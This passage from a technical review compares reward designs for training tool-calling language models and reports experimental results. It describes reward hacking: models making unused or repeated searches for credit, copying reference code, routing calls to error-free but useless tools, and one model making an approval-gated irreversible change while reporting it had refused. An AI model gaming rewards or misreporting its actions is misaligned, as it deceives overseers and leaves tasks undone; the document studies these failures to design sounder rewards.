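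A matching reward wouldn't give full credit for an empty program, but some of the rules described earlier come close to rewarding the model just for making a call. Acikgoz and colleagues' format reward gives points for writing at least one call, and Paprunia and colleagues' rule gives 0.125 for any call in valid JSON.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious version in models that research questions using several search tools. A typical reward for these models combines a format score with a score for the final answer. A model can earn a high reward this way even if its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned, which Ma and colleagues call "tool-call hacking". For instance, it may answer from memory and run searches without using the results.

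They measured how widely a model spreads its calls over K tools with normalized entropy:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Here p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i. The measure is 1 if the model uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. It fell during training for DeepResearcher, a search agent trained with format and answer rewards. Narrower tool use is only indirect evidence of tool-call hacking, because one tool may be the best choice for most of the questions.

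Ma and colleagues' remedy is to test whether the model's judgment of its search results depends on what they say. The model has to state whether the latest results were helpful and cite the ones it used. The training program then replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and measures how far the model's probability of answering "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6. The model trained this way was also less easily distracted than DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The method also included other rewards and fine-tuning on examples from GPT-5, so the replacement test may not be responsible for the difference.

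### Nine searches for one release date

In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the clearest case of a model receiving credit for calls while getting worse at its task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by cropping the images and searching the web. For each training question, they stored a list of necessary steps, each with a goal, a tool and the information the model should obtain.

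This isn't a matching reward in the sense used so far. Another language model judges whether a call pursues one of the goals, so the search terms can differ from any stored example. The judge also checks whether the model's next piece of reasoning contains the needed information. For a question with N necessary steps, the reward for the calls is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\left(0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D\right)$$

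H_info is the number of necessary facts the model obtained, and H_goal is the number of goals it pursued. M is the number of calls that served none of the goals, and D is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. The total reward also includes points for format and the final answer.

In one ablation, Long and colleagues removed the credit for information and the penalty for repeats, but kept the answer reward. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the average number of calls per question.

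| Reward, besides format | Search questions | Visual questions | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, goals, information, repeat penalty | 59.44 | 83.36 | 1.55 |
| Answer and goals | 34.58 | 83.37 | 5.36 |
| Answer only | 58.02 | 85.12 | 3.11 |

When the model received credit for goals but not for information, its accuracy on search questions fell to 34.58% and it made more than three times as many calls. Comparison with the answer-only model suggests that adding credit for goals alone was worse than adding nothing, but the comparison isn't strict because the answer-only model trained on a smaller dataset.

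In one example, the model had to find out when the game *Stray* came out on Nintendo Switch. The first search returned the date, but the model searched for it eight more times before giving the correct answer. The model trained with the full reward searched only once.

In the training curves, the reward for answers collapsed after about step 100, while the reward for calls rose to about 1.6. The printed formula can't exceed 1, because it credits each goal only once. The ablation therefore probably rewarded repeated calls as well, which would explain why the model made so many. The 34.58% comes from the final checkpoint, after the collapse, so stopping earlier would have given a better model.

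The ablation removed two parts at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. A further run kept the information credit and dropped only the repeat penalty. Its answer reward stayed stable, but 13.5% of its calls were redundant, compared with 1.0% under the full reward. The information credit was apparently enough to prevent the collapse, and adding the penalty removed most of the remaining redundant calls.

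A matching reward likewise gives points for a call before anyone knows whether its result is useful. But in single-step training, the example ends after one answer, so the model can't collect points by repeating a search turn after turn. It could do so if training ran whole conversations and gave points for every matching call.

### Observed and suspected exploitation

A model has learned to exploit the reward when training has pushed it toward behavior that earns reward without doing the task. Credit for a useless call doesn't by itself show this. The model that mistyped the customer number made an ordinary mistake, and the formula penalized it too little.

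Models were observed exploiting rewards with comment-only programs and repeated searches, but neither reward compared calls with a reference. The closest observation for matching rewards comes from Paprunia and colleagues, who report that their models added redundant calls and filled in arbitrary values when penalties were mild. Other accounts propose exploitation to explain a disappointing score, as when Zhang and colleagues suggest that partial credit led to reward hacking.

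Qian and colleagues found one clear case where higher matching rewards didn't bring better test results. Models briefly fine-tuned before GRPO earned higher rewards during training than models trained with GRPO alone, but did worse on the benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, overall BFCL accuracy was 46.42% with fine-tuning and 52.98% without it. The researchers suspect memorization, which isn't the same as exploiting a loophole, though both can raise the reward without improving the model's general ability.

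Researchers could test for exploitation by regularly running a sample of the model's calls in a sandbox during training. If the matching reward kept rising while the share of calls that produced the intended result fell, the model would be learning to exploit the reward.

### Partial credit as an early step

The main counterargument is that a useless call can still be progress. A model that names the right three tools and gets five of six argument values right is much closer to a correct refund than one that calls no tools. Rewarding the faulty refund is useful if partial credit helps the model get this close and a perfect answer then earns more.

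Some evidence supports this. In the Tool Zero experiments described earlier, a lenient reward worked best when it gave way to a strict one early in training. Ma and colleagues also changed their reward as the model improved, giving credit mainly for answers that the cited evidence supported at first, and later for correct answers. With a fixed average instead, the model learned more slowly at the start and ended up at a lower level. Without any credit for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

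But partial credit is also most likely to reinforce the wrong behavior early in training. *Kevin* (2025) gives an example from outside tool calling. The project trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, and an early 7-billion-parameter model often copied the implementation it was supposed to replace. The researchers think these copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward when the model couldn't write a correct program itself.

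GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. When no response in the group succeeds, a small partial reward for a matching call carries as much weight in training as a success would.

*Kevin* responded by switching to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. That model still took shortcuts, such as rewriting only the easy operations, so *Kevin* gave zero to any answer that used the library's ready-made operations. For tool calls, the equivalent would be to remove partial credit once the model sometimes gets the whole call right. The removal could be timed with Ma and colleagues' method, which shifts the weights according to the model's recent accuracy instead of the number of training steps. A model that still can't find the right customer number would keep its partial credit for longer, but it would also keep earning 2.4 points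 for refunds to the wrong person.

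## Rewarding execution and results instead of similarity

A refund to the wrong customer can earn 2.4 out of 3 from a matching reward because the reward doesn't check where the money went. If the training program runs the model's calls in a test environment, it can check whether they succeeded, what they changed, and whether the user got the right answer.

### Any route to the right answer

An outcome reward is 1 if the task ends in the right answer, whichever calls the model makes, and 0 otherwise. A call that doesn't help reach the answer adds no reward. For the Paris request, the data only need to include an answer such as "rain, 6 degrees", not a list of the valid alternatives.

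The reward can still accept a wrong call by coincidence. If London also expects rain and 6 degrees, the call for London earns 1.

The bigger drawback is that a score of 0 doesn't show which call failed. Suppose a task needs four calls, and the model gets three right but misspells an argument in the fourth. It scores 0, the same as a model that made no calls. If another answer in the group succeeded, GRPO makes the three correct calls less likely along with the faulty one. Over many groups, this error averages out because correct calls appear more often in successful answers than in failed ones, but only if some answers succeed. If each call has a 30% chance of being right, a four-call task succeeds 0.8% of the time. About 94% of groups of eight answers then contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them.

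### TIER: points for the schema, execution and the answer

Kulkarni and colleagues published TIER (Trajectory-Invariant Execution Rewards) in May 2026. TIER doesn't use reference calls. It rewards any sequence of calls that reaches the answer, and it scores some failed attempts higher than others.

The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. Asked for the weather at the destination of the user's next flight, it would write a flight lookup and then a forecast call whose city is "the result of call 0". A program runs the plan and adds up four scores:

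- **Format (0 or 1):** the plan parses. If it doesn't, the whole reward is 0.
- **Schema (0 to 3):** one point if every tool exists, up to one for argument names and up to one for argument types. Each mismatch takes 0.25 off the point concerned. A single invented tool removes all three points.
- **Execution (0 or 1):** every call runs without an error.
- **Answer (0 or 5):** the final output matches the expected answer.

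Dividing the total by 10 puts it between 0 and 1. The table applies the rule to the Paris request, assuming that get_forecast rejects badly formatted dates and that London's weather differs from Paris's.

| Model's call | Format | Schema | Execution | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| unit left out | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| city="London" | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
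| date="tomorrow" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| date=20261207, a number | 1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| A tool that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving out `unit` now loses no points. The weekly forecast is a harder case, because the final output of a chained plan is whatever the last tool returns, and seven days of weather don't equal one day. A strict comparison would give the weekly forecast 5 points, the same as London. How much freedom TIER allows therefore depends on how leniently the program compares answers. Matching rewards have much the same difficulty with argument values.

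A valid plan with a wrong answer earns half the maximum reward, whichever tools it uses, because the schema score only checks that the tools exist, not that they suit the request. TIER can therefore also reinforce a wrong call when no answer in the group is right. For example, in a group of the last four calls in the table, the London call gets an advantage of +1.05.

Kulkarni and colleagues gave a correct answer five points because with lower weights the model earned the points for valid calls and stopped improving. The higher weight helps only when a group of sampled responses includes a correct answer. Otherwise, GRPO rescales whatever differences remain in the other rewards.

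TIER also gives one score for the whole plan. The score reflects the kind of error the model made, but good and bad calls within the same plan still receive the same score in training.

### The DepthBench experiment

To test the reward, Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench, a set of 1,710 hand-written requests that need zero to six calls each. Its 163 tools all work and always return the same result for the same input. The tools differ from those used in training, and each request comes with distractors that resemble the right tools.

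They trained Qwen3-8B on 944 requests with three different rewards, sampling eight answers per request, and tested it on the other 766. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of calls, with the item counts in the first row inferred from the percentages.

| | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 51 | 480 | 95 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Untrained | 76.47 | 48.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
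| Untrained, three examples in the prompt | 88.24 | 85.25 | 72.12 | 59.55 | 69.57 | 57.50 | 50.25 |
| Outcome reward | 98.04 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching reward (ToolRL) | 92.16 | 90.00 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER | 98.04 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90.00 | 90.00 |

TIER scored 90% on both five-call and six-call tasks, which is nine out of ten in each case. Even with so few tasks, the difference between 18 out of 20 and 0 out of 20 isn't due to luck in the choice of test items. Luck in training is harder to rule out because the table has only one run per reward.

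The outcome reward failed, as the arithmetic above suggests it would. The untrained model solved no task that needed two or more calls, so in nearly every group for those tasks, all the attempts must have scored 0. But adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the same untrained model to 72% on tasks that needed two calls. Apparently it could already chain calls and failed mostly because it didn't write the chain in the right format. A little fine-tuning beforehand, or examples in the training prompts, might have produced enough successes for the outcome reward to work. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't try either, so their result applies to an outcome reward that starts from almost no successes.

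They also removed parts of TIER, always keeping the scores for format and answer:

| Reward | 1 call | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, answer and execution | 87.29 | 12.63 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, answer and schema | 95.21 | 14.74 | 20.00 | 22.22 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90.00 | 90.00 |

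Adding credit for execution without the schema checks lowered single-call accuracy by 7 points. In the training logs, the model sent most requests to a few "safe" tools that always ran without errors, whether or not they answered the question. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the schema checks prevent this. It's not obvious how, because a call to a safe tool passes the schema checks too.

Even more surprisingly, adding one point out of ten for execution raised accuracy at two calls from 15% to 98% (third and fourth rows). Perhaps the model was connecting its calls wrongly, such as by passing a whole flight record to a tool that takes only a city. A placeholder could pass the schema checks and fail only when the plan runs.

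The timing of a sudden improvement could also explain the result. In a separate run with the full reward and standard GRPO, the average training reward stayed between 0.72 and 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then jumped toward 0.9 after step 400. If the model learns to chain calls in a sudden jump like this, the result of a single 1,000-step run may depend only on whether the jump happens before the run ends. Repeating the partial-reward runs with several random seeds would show whether timing is the explanation.

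### Did the matching reward fail by punishing alternatives?

Kulkarni and colleagues blame the matching reward's failure on its low scores for valid alternatives, which they say become more common in longer tasks.

The reward can score a correct plan lower than a wrong one. One of their examples asks for Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2. A plan can find the restaurants and then filter by cuisine and rating in either order. If the reference filters by cuisine first, a plan that filters by rating first has two placeholders in different calls from the reference, and the formula from Qian and colleagues gives it 1.67 out of 3. A plan that follows the reference order but asks for Chinese restaurants gets 2.33.

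But it doesn't explain the whole failure well. Accuracy was already down to 15% at two calls, where few alternatives exist. If the second call needs the first one's result, only one order works. Accuracy then rose slightly up to four calls, although punished alternatives should have become more common. The model failed all 20 tasks with five or six calls, and this drop was probably not due to chance, because a model that still succeeded 24% of the time would fail all 20 only 0.4% of the time.

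The ablation is stronger evidence against the explanation. The reward for format, answer and schema doesn't use a reference call, so it can't penalize an alternative for differing from one. Yet the model trained with it failed in almost the same way as the model trained with the matching reward. On tasks with two, three and four calls, it solved 14, 15 and 10, compared with 14, 13 and 11 for the matching-reward model. Neither solved any tasks with five or six calls. The same problem may have limited both models.

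NestFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. A model trained to match references should do well on it, and if it doesn't, alternative answers can't be the reason. Training with the matching reward gave 47.6%, and TIER gave 68.4%.

The BFCL results point to a different problem altogether. Kulkarni and colleagues trained these models on 1,240 DepthBench examples:

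| Training | Overall | Non-live | Live | Multi-turn | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.31 | 88.81 | 78.54 | 33.38 | 79.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.47 | 84.12 | 79.52 | 19.25 | 90.33 |
| Outcome reward | 66.30 | 85.00 | 78.72 | 34.00 | 83.56 |
| Matching reward | 37.27 | 84.10 | 43.98 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| TIER | 68.92 | 85.94 | 81.96 | 39.12 | 87.65 |

After training with the matching reward, the model correctly made no call in only 0.81% of the cases where no tool fitted. Qian and colleagues' own Qwen models, trained with the same reward from the start, scored between 56% and 85% on that test. The right response to these items is to make no call, so there are no alternative calls to punish, and the 0.81% score means the model had started calling tools almost every time.

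A 7-billion-parameter model that Qian and colleagues had first fine-tuned on 400 examples scored only 14.19% after GRPO. But it had scored 8.11% before GRPO, so the reward doesn't seem to have caused the low score. In Kulkarni and colleagues' run, one possible cause of the poor result is the handling of requests that need no call. The printed formula leaves that case undefined, so every team has to write its own rule. However, the model trained with the matching reward correctly declined 47 of the 51 DepthBench requests that no tool could answer, which is evidence against this explanation.

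Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often training penalized a correct alternative. Because the tools can be run, it would be easy to measure the share of plans that reach the right answer but receive less than the full matching reward. If that share were high and grew with the number of calls, the explanation would be much better supported.

### How far TIER's advantage extends

TIER beat the outcome reward by 32 points overall on DepthBench. On BFCL the gap was 2.6 points, and 5.1 on multi-turn tasks, so most of the advantage didn't carry over.

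Kulkarni and colleagues tested only one model size. They trained well over 100 configurations during the project and chose TIER's weights by preliminary tuning, while the other two rewards used the same training settings as TIER. The optimizer seems to matter less, since three variants of the training method all scored above 93% overall with TIER's reward.

The tools in the experiment were also cheap, repeatable and safe. If a model were trained against a live payment system with eight answers per request, it could issue the same refund eight times.

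Most existing datasets have no working tools. To train on ToolACE and xLAM, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced each tool with a program that repeats the arguments it receives. They counted a call as correct if its required arguments equaled those in the reference and ignored optional arguments, so this is still a matching reward, though a lenient one. The resulting models scored 64.66% and 63.02% on BFCL, about the same as the untrained model, and scored well below it on multi-turn tasks.

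### What a check of the final state misses

For tasks that change something instead of producing an answer, the alternative is a final-state reward. It gives nothing for a refund to the wrong customer, and it is the same whether the model closed the ticket before or after the refund.

Checking the stored result can also catch errors that nothing else reveals. In one case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, an agent chose the right email account and the right tool but set a field to the text "False" instead of a Boolean value. The call succeeded, and the user was told that it had worked. Only a check of the stored value, including its type, revealed the mistake.

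Checking only the final state can't show whether a model performed a lookup correctly, because lookups don't change the state. A model could earn full reward on every lookup task without calling a function.

The same problem arises in tasks where nothing should change. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, includes customer-service requests that the agent should refuse, where any change to the database counts as a failure. Checking the database alone can't distinguish an agent that applied the refund policy from one that never read the request.

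In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), 9 of 206 tasks that write to a database finish with no net change. Leaving out a call or making it twice can also produce the same final state as making it once. Repeating a call is harmless if it sets a ticket to "resolved", but not if it emails the customer, and the database may not record the emails.

The check also has to compare the whole database. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) points out that a check written for the goal covers only the fields the goal mentions, while damage can occur in any other field. Reading the conversation can't replace this comparison, because a model may misreport what it did. In 12 of 16 runs of one test, Llama 3.3 70B made an irreversible change that required approval but said it had refused. The other two models also made the change, but almost always openly.

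### EnvFactory: half reference, half database

Xu and colleagues argue that neither reference calls nor the final state can settle on their own whether a run was correct, and their EnvFactory system combines the two:

$$R = \alpha \, R_{\text{traj}} + (1 - \alpha) \, R_{\text{state}} - \gamma \, P_{\text{length}}$$

R_traj measures how well the calls match the reference sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1. R_state measures whether the final database is equivalent to the desired one, and P_length penalizes needlessly long sequences. The weights α and γ are fixed. A filtering step also marks arguments whose values don't affect correctness, such as a limit on the number of search results.

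Suppose α is 0.5, R_state is 1 or 0, and there is no length penalty. A refund to the wrong customer might score 0.83 on matching and 0 on the database, for a total of 0.42. A correct refund by an unusual route might score 0.5 on matching and 1 on the database, for a total of 0.75. The correct refund gets the higher total, although matching alone would have ranked it lower.

For lookups, the combined reward produces exactly the same advantages as a pure matching reward. Every answer leaves the database unchanged, so R_state adds the same 0.5 to each answer's reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. Only half the matching reward remains, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of one half. The combined reward therefore has all the faults of pure matching, except where the marked arguments help.

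Xu and colleagues compared five values of α on BFCL. An equal split between matching and the final-state reward did best, peaking at 41.38%, and both extremes did worse. This is the most direct comparison of the two rewards, and it supports using both. The weakness of the pure final-state reward makes sense given how it rewards lookups. However, the result rests on peak scores, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

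Training their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the reward alone raised its multi-turn score from 33.50% to the 41.38% above. Their full method fine-tunes the model first, which raised the score to 44.25%, and then trains it with the reward, which raised it to 48.50%. On MCP-Atlas, a test that uses real tool servers, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 5.15% to 8.25%, and the reward then raised it to 13.75%. The reward therefore improved on fine-tuning alone in both tests, though these figures don't separate the contributions of its two halves.

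### *Synthesize and Reward*: running the calls without checking the result

*Synthesize and Reward* also combines references with working tools, but uses the tools differently. Its reward, called PROVE, has five parts:

$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,C + 0.2\,N + 0.1\,A - 0.15\,E$$

- **V, validity:** each call earns a third for an existing tool, a third for having the required arguments with suitable types, and a third for running without an error. V is the average over the model's calls.
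- **C, coverage:** the fraction of reference calls that the model made with all the right argument names, counting a call only if it comes after the calls it depends on.
- **N, tool names:** the fraction of the model's calls whose tool appears in the reference.
- **A, argument values:** the average fraction of values equal to the reference, over the calls already paired for coverage.
- **E, excess:** the penalty for calls beyond the allowance. For n reference calls, the allowance is n plus half of n, rounded up, so a three-call task allows five.

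If the right response is to make no call, the reward is 1 for making none and 0 otherwise.

The coverage score partly solves the problem of order. A language model examines every pair of tools in advance and decides whether one needs the other's result or must run before it. Independent lookups can then come in any order.

The weights produce an odd result for the three-call refund task from the previous section. The table assumes customer 4812 exists, so the wrong refund goes through.

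| Model's answer | 0.5 V | 0.5 C | 0.2 N | 0.1 A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| Refund to the wrong customer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Same as the reference, refund issued twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| No email | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.13 |

Under PROVE's reward, a model loses about 1% of the reward for refunding the wrong customer, a tenth of what it loses for failing to send the email, and nothing for refunding the right customer twice. PROVE runs every call but checks only for error messages. Its 20 tool servers keep a database, but PROVE never checks it after the calls. Adding EnvFactory's state check would catch both refund errors.

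An ablation removed each part in turn from the training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The scores are for BFCL's multi-turn tasks, τ²-bench (customer-service conversations with a simulated user) and T-Eval (a test of separate tool-use skills):

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
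| No excess penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| No tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| No argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| No allowance for extra calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Removing the allowance, so that the penalty starts with the first extra call, worsened results on BFCL and τ²-bench more than removing the penalty altogether. This may be because the model needs to make lookups that the reference doesn't contain. Removing the score for argument values worsened results most on τ²-bench, where wrong values change the simulated company's records.

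These readings are tentative because the runs vary a lot. In one of the paper's tests, Abdelaziz and colleagues changed only the model that generated the training data. The BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, and they describe the test's overall results as within noise. None of the ablations changed the BFCL score by much more than those 6.4 points.

They also fine-tuned four models on the same data. Training with the reward did better than fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, and fine-tuning left three of the four models worse at τ²-bench than before training. They chose GRPO's learning rate for each model from a small search but don't mention one for fine-tuning, so a weak baseline may again explain part of the gap. The experiments include neither a pure matching reward nor a pure outcome reward, so they don't show how much running the tools contributed.

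### Critical-State RL: judging a decision by what follows

An outcome reward could be more informative if it covered one decision at a time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, do this for conversations in which a tool is missing at first. Suppose the user asks for a refund but issue_refund isn't available until the next turn. The model should hold off and then make the refund once the tool appears. Their reward for the first response is

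$$z = \text{no\_write} \times \text{consequence}$$

The first factor is 1 if the response changes nothing and 0 if it does. Lookups are allowed, because BFCL doesn't penalize them either. The second factor, from 0 to 1, scores whether the model's next response contains the required call. The model is trained only on the first response. The reward still depends on a reference, because the program compares the next call's name and arguments with a stored call, though it is lenient about the arguments.

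Training this way raised the accuracy of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on BFCL's missing-tool tasks from 40.8% to 45.2%. The accuracy of Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, with reasoning switched off, changed little, from 11.0% to 13.5%.

Gemma already held off on calling a function 97% of the time, so it had little left to learn about the first response. The rewards still varied because the next response sometimes failed. In one group, every first response was a clean refusal, yet some earned a reward of 1 and others 0. GRPO would then reinforce some of these refusals and suppress others for no good reason.

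Chen and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation with a standard formula:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z \mid x) = \operatorname{Var}_a\big(Q(x, a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Var}(z \mid x, a)\big]$$

Here x is the conversation so far, a is the current response, and Q(x, a) is the average reward that follows it. The first term measures how much the choice of response matters, and the second measures luck in what comes later. To estimate them, they sampled eight responses to the same conversation and continued each one four times. They then trained Gemma on each of two responses separately, the one before the missing piece arrives and the one after:

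| Task | Response trained | Variance due to the response | BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | Before | 0.0103 | 14.0 → 9.5 |
| Missing tool | After | 0.0267 | 14.0 → 28.3 |
| Missing argument | Before | 0.0361 | 43.5 → 47.3 |
| Missing argument | After | 0.0000 | 43.5 → 44.5 |

In both tasks, training produced the largest gains where the choice of response mattered most. The two larger gains are averages over four training runs, and the other two results come from single runs. Two tasks is a small sample, but the 14-point gain is much larger than the differences between runs.

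That gain came from the response after the tool appears, which is scored by a lenient match against the required call. A matching reward therefore worked well when applied to the right moment in the conversation. The smaller improvement, on Nemotron, came from scoring a decision by its later consequence.

Chen and colleagues also trained Gemma on the missing-argument task with rewards from all the rest of the conversation. Compared with training only the selected response, this raised the validation score in the training environment from 0.77 to 0.997 but lowered the BFCL score from 47.3% to 45.0%. The BFCL difference is about five of 200 test items in a single run, so it is at most weak evidence that rewarding whole conversations makes overfitting to the training tasks more likely.

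*StateAlign* (2026) applies the same idea to clarifying questions, which most matching rewards penalize. If the model asks for missing information, the training program supplies the stored answer and continues the conversation. It rewards the question if the model then makes the right call, which still means matching the stored function and arguments. If the model tries to act before it has the information, the run ends with a reward of 0. For example, when a customer with two orders says "refund my order," the model can earn a reward by asking which order they mean, but not by guessing.

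### Using partial credit only for failures

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) suggests another way to combine the rewards. An outcome reward identifies successful runs, and only failed runs receive partial credit, based on how close they came to succeeding. A successful run has already met all the intermediate requirements, so scoring them separately would count them twice.

The paper scores progress with a list of requirements, but similarity to a reference could also measure it. In the restaurant example, both orders of the filters would earn 1 because both give the right list. The request for Chinese restaurants has a matching score of 8 out of 9, and failures would count at half weight, so it would earn 0.44. No failure could then score higher than a valid alternative. If every attempt in a group failed, the near miss would still get a positive advantage, as it does with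 any partial credit.

### What each reward requires

The designs differ in what someone has to build before training starts.

| Reward | Reference calls | Working tools | Stored answer or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | No | Yes | Answer |
| TIER | No | Yes | Answer |
| EnvFactory | Yes | Yes | Final database |
| PROVE | Yes | Yes | No |

A stored answer can be as hard to get as a reference call. Somebody often has to run a plan to find the answer, and if the plan is wrong, the reward will penalize every correct run. Answers also go out of date. "Rain, 6 degrees" is right only if the forecast tool returns the same weather each time, so the test environment has to be frozen. EnvFactory's tools, for example, must take the current date from the stored scenario, not the computer's clock.

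A lack of working tools used to be the main obstacle to rewarding execution, but models can now write the tools. Xu and colleagues' pipeline finds documentation for a real service, writes a simulated version with its own database, and tests and repairs the code. One environment takes about three minutes and 220,000 tokens, and 93% of attempts succeed. They built 85 environments with 842 tools this way. Each conversation needs its own copy of the data so that one attempt at a refund doesn't alter the next, and these separate copies slow large runs.
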